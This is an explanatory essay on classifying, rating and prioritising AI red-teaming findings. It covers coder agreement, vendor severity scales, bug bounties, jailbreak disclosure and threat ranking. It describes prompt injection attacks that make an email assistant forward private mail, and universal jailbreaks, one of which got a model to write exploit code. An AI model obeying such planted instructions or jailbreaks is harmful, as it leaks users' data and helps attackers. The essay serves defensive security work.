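Researchers who sort material into classes call the people who do it coders, and often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa. The measure allows for the fact that two people who guessed would sometimes agree:

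kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders sort the same 100 findings into security, safety and fairness. The first puts 50, 30 and 20 in those categories, and the second puts 60, 20 and 20. They agree on 80 findings, so the observed agreement is 0.80. If each had sorted at random in those proportions, the expected agreement would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.40. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40), or about 0.67. The coders achieved two thirds of the possible improvement over chance, but a fifth of the findings could still go to different teams depending on who sorted them.

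The correction for chance matters most when one class dominates. Suppose each coder files 90 findings under security, five under safety and five under fairness. They agree on 80 security findings but on none of the safety or fairness ones. The observed agreement is again 0.80, but chance alone would give 0.815, so kappa is about −0.08. A manager who saw only the 80% would think the categories worked well, even though the coders disagreed about every finding that either of them filed under safety or fairness.

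Neither Cisco's report nor MIT's measures whether reviewers assign risks to the same classes. At MIT, one reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues say they haven't formally tested whether independent users can classify new risks reliably. In a trial, two of their reviewers agreed on whether to include 21 of 23 documents. That shows they had a clear idea of what counts as a list of risks, but not whether they would have put the same risk in the same class. The 60% agreement in IMDA's exercise concerned only whether an answer was biased at all.

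A red team can easily run its own test. For example, it could have a security engineer and a fairness specialist separately classify the same 50 old findings, then look at the ones they classified differently. If most of the disagreements involve the same two classes, the team should rewrite the definitions of those classes. A high kappa still wouldn't prove that the coders were right, since two people with the same training may make the same mistake.

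### Exercises that differ as much as the lists

Shared categories are also of limited use if teams run very different tests. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six exercises, mostly by AI companies, and 104 research papers. Some exercises had one round and others had several. One looked for risks to national security, but it was more common to look for "harmful" behaviour in general. Volunteers and paid members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two exercises went on for six or seven months before a model's release.

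These differences affected what people found. When testers had little time and broad instructions, some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Such an exercise could produce hundreds of findings and still leave most of a typology's classes untested. Readers often couldn't check this because only three of the six exercises released specific examples of harmful behaviour. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

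Feffer and colleagues sorted the papers by whether people would agree that the risks were harmful. They found 69 papers that dealt only with risks on which people may disagree, such as hate speech, and 19 that dealt only with risks they considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaked private information. Fourteen papers dealt with both kinds and two with neither. Feffer and colleagues worry that researchers spend too much effort on output that may be acceptable in some settings.

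It is not always clear whether an output is harmful or which category it belongs in. An assistant that gives out an employee's phone number may be leaking private information, or it may be working as intended as a company directory. Even people who agree that it is a harmful leak could classify it differently in Cisco's framework, under either data leakage or the content type for personal information.

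Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as the answer to every concern about a model's safety "verges on security theater". They propose a set of questions for planning and reporting an exercise. Before it starts, for example, a team should say why it chose one vulnerability over others and how much risk it would accept. Afterwards, it should say what it spent and who is responsible for repairs.

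Later work suggests that the problem has persisted. Rawat and colleagues found no consistent policy for measuring whether an attack had succeeded, and in 2025 Majumdar and colleagues still saw no consensus on scope or criteria. At the end of that year, Chang and colleagues wrote that the industry had yet to build standard tests across AI systems. Companies now share more names for failures than they did in early 2024, but shared names don't make their results comparable. Two teams could both report "goal hijacking" even if one had tested for it for an afternoon and the other for six months.

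### Can any list be complete?

Any list of threats will sooner or later have gaps, because it contains only harms that somebody has already seen or imagined, and new capabilities bring harms that nobody has imagined yet. One example is the romantic attachment that Microsoft's testers had to consider with GPT-4o. Chang and colleagues accept that gaps are inevitable and call their framework "living", though they also call it the most comprehensive AI threat taxonomy to date.

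One reply is that a typology can be complete in its dimensions even if the list of values under each one keeps growing. Every failure has a cause, a weakness and somebody it harms. Romantic attachment is a new kind of impact, but a team that already records impacts can add it without a new scheme.

The history of MIT's classifications is a fair test of this reply. Slattery and colleagues based their domains on an older list of six areas of risk from language models. Many risks didn't fit, including attacks on AI systems and failures of the systems themselves, so they revised the list until it had seven domains. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists 24 subdomains, up from 23 in 2024. The reply holds for the domains, because the values grew while the dimension stayed the same.

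The classification by cause began with Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 scheme for dangerous AI, which had only two dimensions, timing and cause. The possible causes were deliberate human action, human mistakes, the system's environment, and the system becoming dangerous independently. The cause dimension combined who caused the danger with whether anyone intended it, so a tester could record a human mistake but could not distinguish an AI system's mistake from something it did in pursuit of a goal. Slattery and colleagues later used separate dimensions for entity and intent.

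Adding a dimension takes more work than adding a value, because someone has to review the old cases. Every case filed under "independently" would need a decision about intent, and the original reports may not contain enough information to make it. Adding a value can also require reviewing old cases, but usually fewer of them.

Microsoft's 2026 revision of its list of agent failures made seven additions, all of which seem to fit into the five parts of the company's typology, mostly as new techniques. The Hugging Face break-in fits less neatly, because listing the system itself as the Actor changes what "Actor" means.

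So the reply holds for most additions, but it doesn't guarantee that the dimensions are the right ones. Having a dimension also doesn't mean testers will think of every threat that belongs in it. One called "impact" gives them somewhere to record romantic attachment, but doesn't prompt them to think of it.

Adding the value "other" makes any dimension complete, as in MIT's typology, so the share of cases coded "other" is worth tracking. In MIT's collection, 21% of the coded risks have "other" as their entity, and 25% have it as their timing. The entity figure includes both risks that people and AI cause jointly and risks whose source didn't name a cause. A red team could separate these with the values "several causes" and "unknown". If the share of "several causes" grows, the typology probably needs a new value. If the share of "unknown" grows, testers should write better reports.

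## How do the categories decide what is tested and fixed first?

Suppose a tester finds that a stranger's hidden text can make the email assistant forward private mail. Once the red team reports the problem, someone has to judge how serious it is, find the people who can fix it, and decide whether customers can keep using the product in the meantime. The category affects each of these steps. Microsoft, for example, gives a severity rating to a leak of private mail but not to an unfair shortlist.

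### Microsoft's bug bar

A bug bar is a scale for rating how severe a flaw is. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a machine learning supplement to Microsoft's bug bar, and the company announced a classification for AI products in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023).

Microsoft now divides AI vulnerabilities into two classes. Inference manipulation means changing the model's response to a request without changing the model, as in prompt injection. Inferential information disclosure means using the model's answers to infer details about its training data, its design or other people's input.

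For manipulation, the rating depends on what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything. A flaw is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the user clicking anything, and Important if the user has to click. By this rule, EchoLeak would be Critical and SearchLeak, which needed one click, would be Important, though Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

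For disclosure, the rating depends mainly on how confidential the information is.

| What the attacker learns | If it is confidential | If it is public |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low |
| The contents of a training record | Important | Low |
| Another user's input | Important | Low |
| How to make a working copy of the model | Critical | Low |

The attacker must also be able to reach sufficient confidence, so a method that guesses only slightly better than chance doesn't count.

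A customer might disagree with the last two rows, which rate the theft of Microsoft's model above the theft of a customer's private message. However, a message stolen through prompt injection can also be rated Critical, so the same message can get different ratings depending on how the attacker obtained it.

Microsoft doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, but its red team lists such disclosures among agent failures. A red team should therefore record a leaked prompt even though it gets no rating.

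The June 2026 version of the ratings also gives no severity to an injection that only lets an attacker influence the output. The supplier's hidden text that removes a rival's cheaper offer from a summary would therefore have no severity rating, even though it could cost the user a lot of money.

### Safety and fairness without a rating

Microsoft assesses harmful content separately, deciding whether a report is in scope for investigation but giving it no severity rating "at this stage". The categories include self-harm, hate speech, dangerous weapons and fairness, which covers biased outcomes and worse service for some groups. To decide on scope, Microsoft considers how detailed the answer was, whether the information was already available, and how the user interacted with the product.

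An unfair shortlist therefore fits a category. The doubled dose fits less well, because the category for false information requires an intent to deceive. Microsoft says the list isn't exhaustive, so the company could still investigate the dose.

The missing ratings matter because Microsoft promises to always prioritise flaws rated Important or Critical in its online services. It makes no such promise about content issues, because they have no ratings. A product manager with one free engineer and two open reports, one of a Critical leak and one of an unrated bias, will probably assign the engineer to the leak without comparing the harm each does.

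### What companies pay outsiders to find

Companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Google launched one for its AI products in October 2025. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) describes it, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives more detail. OpenAI (2026) added a bounty for safety problems to its existing security one. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the rules for jailbreaks of Claude models.

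| Programme | Pays for | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information, copy a model or keep blocking a service | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, and prompt injections as such |
| OpenAI | Planted text that hijacks a user's agent, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's own secrets, ways around account restrictions | Jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns |
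| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Ordinary security flaws, which go to a separate programme |

Despite Google's exclusion of prompt injections, one that forwards a user's mail should still qualify for a reward because it leaks sensitive information. Google bases the reward on the attack's result, and pays up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini.

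A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of requests. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new one about biological threats, while Google's bounty programme wouldn't cover the same discovery in a Google product. The difference reflects what each company wants from its bounty, so a red team shouldn't use either company's bounty to judge how harmful a jailbreak is.

OpenAI's safety and security teams both triage reports and can pass them to each other. This makes sense for an agent that leaks mail, since an outside tester may not know which team owns the problem. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. Bias in how an assistant ranks applicants would probably meet neither condition, because the applicant isn't a user and no single change is likely to remove the bias.

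### Where the other reports go

Google asks people who find harmful content to report it through the feedback button inside its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the button records details such as the model's version and the user's context, which safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. Google's scope table (2023) had already excluded jailbreaks and factual errors from rewards, so a report of a doubled dose would also go through the button.

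Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who work for the AI safety organisations MATS and FAR.AI, tried the button. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), they complain that they got no acknowledgement and had nowhere to explain how a jailbreak worked. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had also emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

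Google's reasoning works for one bad answer, where an engineer needs the model's version and the conversation. It is weaker for a universal jailbreak, because the method matters more than any one answer. It is weaker still for unfair treatment. An applicant who has never seen the assistant can't report the problem by pressing a button in it, and a researcher with thousands of paired CVs can't report a gap in how they are ranked by marking one ranking as harmful.

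Programmes that accept jailbreaks can still restrict what researchers publish. Anthropic requires participants in its biology programme to sign a non-disclosure agreement and get permission before publishing jailbreaks, even those it has fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy protects the public until a jailbreak is fixed, but argue that an indefinite ban mostly protects the company. They prefer Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks, which is unpaid but requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets participants publish once they have agreed the timing with the company.

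Many AI companies have no stated position on AI vulnerabilities. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) classified 46 companies as clarifying how they treat these vulnerabilities, 103 as restrictive and 115, or about 44%, as silent.

### A failure in one use out of a hundred

Generative systems make severity harder to rate because their outputs vary. Suppose a failure occurs in 1% of uses, and a tester tries the product 100 times, with each attempt independent of the others. The chance of never seeing the failure is:

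0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%

If a failure occurs in one use out of 100, a tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a million customer uses will produce about 10,000 failures. If it occurs in one use out of 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 attempts, and a million uses will still produce about 100 failures.

This assumes the attempts are independent, which often isn't true. Suppose instead that 1% of possible requests always trigger the failure and the rest never do. A tester who sends ten different requests ten times each has also made 100 attempts, but the chance of missing the failure is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Varying the wording therefore matters as much for rare failures as for bias.

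The average rate is also misleading when an attacker can choose the wording that works best and try again. If an injection works one time in ten, an attacker who sends ten emails has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI pays for a report of planted text hijacking an agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Microsoft's first attack on an assistant's memory succeeded four times in ten, so it would have missed this threshold. OpenAI doesn't specify how many attempts a researcher must make, and the threshold is rather unreliable in small tests. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten attempts.

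The threshold is reasonable for a bounty, because staff have to reproduce what they pay for, but it would be a poor test of severity. An injection that works 10% of the time could still steal mail from 100 of every 1,000 people who receive it.

### A rating that changes while the model stays the same

Severity can also change with what attackers could already do without the product. Anthropic has proposed a scale for cyber jailbreaks, with five levels from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up scores for four things:

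- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find the technique

The company illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then would have given an attacker a capability no other tool offered. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero, even though the model behaves identically.

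This is a good reason to date every severity rating. It also means a red team has to check other companies' products, because part of a rating depends on them. Anthropic treats the total as a minimum and lets reviewers raise it, for example if a jailbreak has no quick fix.

### What automation can and can't do

Few testers would send the same request 300 times by hand. Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, a free Python toolkit, to run tests on a larger scale. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it contains sets of prompts, tools that convert them into other forms such as base64, automated attack strategies, and scorers that judge the output. A tester can use it to repeat and vary an attack, then estimate how often the failure occurs.

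When failures are rare, an automatic scorer can flag more harmless answers than real failures. Suppose a product fails in 100 of 10,000 answers, and the scorer catches 90 of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 harmless answers. These error rates are invented, but they would produce 90 correct flags and 99 false ones. People would still have to read all 189 flagged answers, though that is much quicker than reading 10,000.

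Some of those answers will need a specialist to check them, such as a pharmacist for a dose. Bullwinkel and colleagues also leave it to people to decide which risks to test, because a toolkit can only repeat a test that somebody has thought of. They warn that testers may have to read a lot of disturbing material, and recommend letting them step away from it and giving them mental health support.

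### Who has to repair it?

A product maker often buys its model from another company, so a finding may need repairs in several places. In September 2025 NVIDIA argued for a clear division between models and the software around them in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public register in which EchoLeak has a number.

According to NVIDIA, a CVE should identify a particular weakness that somebody can fix. The company thinks a model almost never fails at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and that the problems found in a model are almost never unique to it. All models can memorise data or respond badly to hostile input, so issuing a CVE for each one would add nothing to what everyone already knows.

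NVIDIA compares this with a database that answers an attacker's queries as designed. The fault is in the application that let the attacker send them. Similarly, the software around a model should control access, watch for suspicious queries and filter the output. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that somebody has deliberately trained to contain a backdoor, because that fault is in one identifiable file.

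David C's objection to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection also applies here, because a language model can't reliably separate commands from data. But his advice to limit the model's permissions is for the product maker, so his objection weakens NVIDIA's analogy more than its conclusion.

These problems also probably aren't much the same in every model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four advanced models. A company choosing between the four would want to know which two had them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want a third party to receive reports and notify every affected developer, since one jailbreak may work on several companies' models. They don't discuss NVIDIA's argument, and their proposal doesn't require a CVE for each model.

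NVIDIA is probably right about the register, because an engineer can't act on a record with no specific repair. But companies that build on the model still need some shared record of a jailbreak, or each will have to discover it separately.

To defend against hidden text that makes the assistant forward mail, the model developer can train the model to resist such instructions, the product maker can require the user's approval before anything is sent, and the customer can choose which mailboxes the assistant may read. All three should act, but the product maker's fix is the most effective because the product maker controls the "send" function.

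NVIDIA also includes bias among the properties that product makers must address in their design. They can test the rankings or remove the ranking feature, but they can't see or change the training data. They would have somewhat less work if the model developer told them which groups it had tested. The customer can decide not to use the assistant for recruitment, but a patient who reads a wrong dose has no comparable choice unless the product shows the pharmacist's original message with the summary.

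### A withdrawn model and a stricter filter

A severity rating doesn't necessarily determine whether a company delays a release. Microsoft's bug bar ranks repairs but has no rule for delaying or withdrawing a product, and a government may make that decision instead of the company.

Anthropic released the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) recounts how researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government restricted foreigners' access to both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

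Anthropic considered the finding minor because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the severity scale it proposed afterwards would support it, because the jailbreak added little to existing tools. But comparing the result with other models is the right test, and outsiders can check it.

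To get the model back into use, Anthropic trained a stricter filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It doesn't say how many more, so readers can't tell how much the added security reduces the model's usefulness. Users whose requests trigger the filter still get an answer, but from an older model.

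A stricter filter can also be unfair. Suppose a filter for abusive language wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages in standard English and 3% in a dialect whose speakers use a supposed insult as a friendly greeting. If its developers make it stricter and both rates double, the gap grows from two percentage points to four. If only one message in 20 is in the dialect, the overall rate of false alarms rises from 1.1% to 2.2%, and neither figure shows that dialect speakers fare much worse. A team can measure the real difference by recording false alarms separately for each group.

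Correcting one bias may also create another. In hiring tests by Gao and colleagues, most of the newer models favoured Black names, while the oldest had favoured White ones. They suspect that changes in training caused the shift, but they didn't test that explanation. A red team should therefore repeat its safety and fairness tests after a security repair, and its security tests after changes made for safety or fairness.

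### Ranking three threats

Suppose the email assistant has three known problems and its maker can work on only one at a time. The red team estimates how many cases each problem would cause in a year and how much harm a typical case would do, on a scale from 1 to 100. It multiplies the two to get a score, then multiplies the score by a weight for the person or organisation harmed. The numbers below are invented.

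| Threat | Cases a year | Harm per case | Score | Who bears it | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen mail (security) | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | The company that bought the assistant | 1 | 1,000 |
| Doubled dose (safety) | 8 | 100 | 800 | The user | 2 | 1,600 |
| Unfair shortlist (fairness) | 300 | 2 | 600 | Applicants | 3 | 1,800 |

Without the weights, the order is security, safety, fairness. With them, it is reversed.

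The argument for the weights is that the company chose the assistant and can insure itself or sue. The user relies on the assistant but can at least see its answer. The applicant never agreed to its use and probably won't find out what happened. One could object that a loss of a given size is equally bad whoever suffers it, and that the team can choose weights to get the result it wants.

The team can partly answer this objection by showing how large the weights must be to change the order. If the company's losses have a weight of 1, the unfair shortlist ranks above the stolen mail only once the applicants' weight exceeds about 1.7. Someone who would count applicants' losses only slightly more than the company's can see that the mail should still come first.

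The table's score for stolen mail also counts harm to the company alone. If half the harm falls on people mentioned in the messages, such as John Doe with his secret job interview, that half should get the third-party weight. The weighted score then becomes 500 × 1 + 500 × 3 = 2,000, and stolen mail returns to the top. A team can do this calculation only if it has recorded who each threat harms.

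The number of cases can also change quickly. If somebody publishes the injection that steals the mail, 20 cases a year could become 200, whereas the number of doubled doses depends mostly on how many people use the assistant for prescriptions.

How long a repair takes matters too. If the product maker needs only a day to stop the assistant from sending mail without approval, it should do that before starting months of work on the rankings. It could switch off the ranking of applicants until that work is finished.
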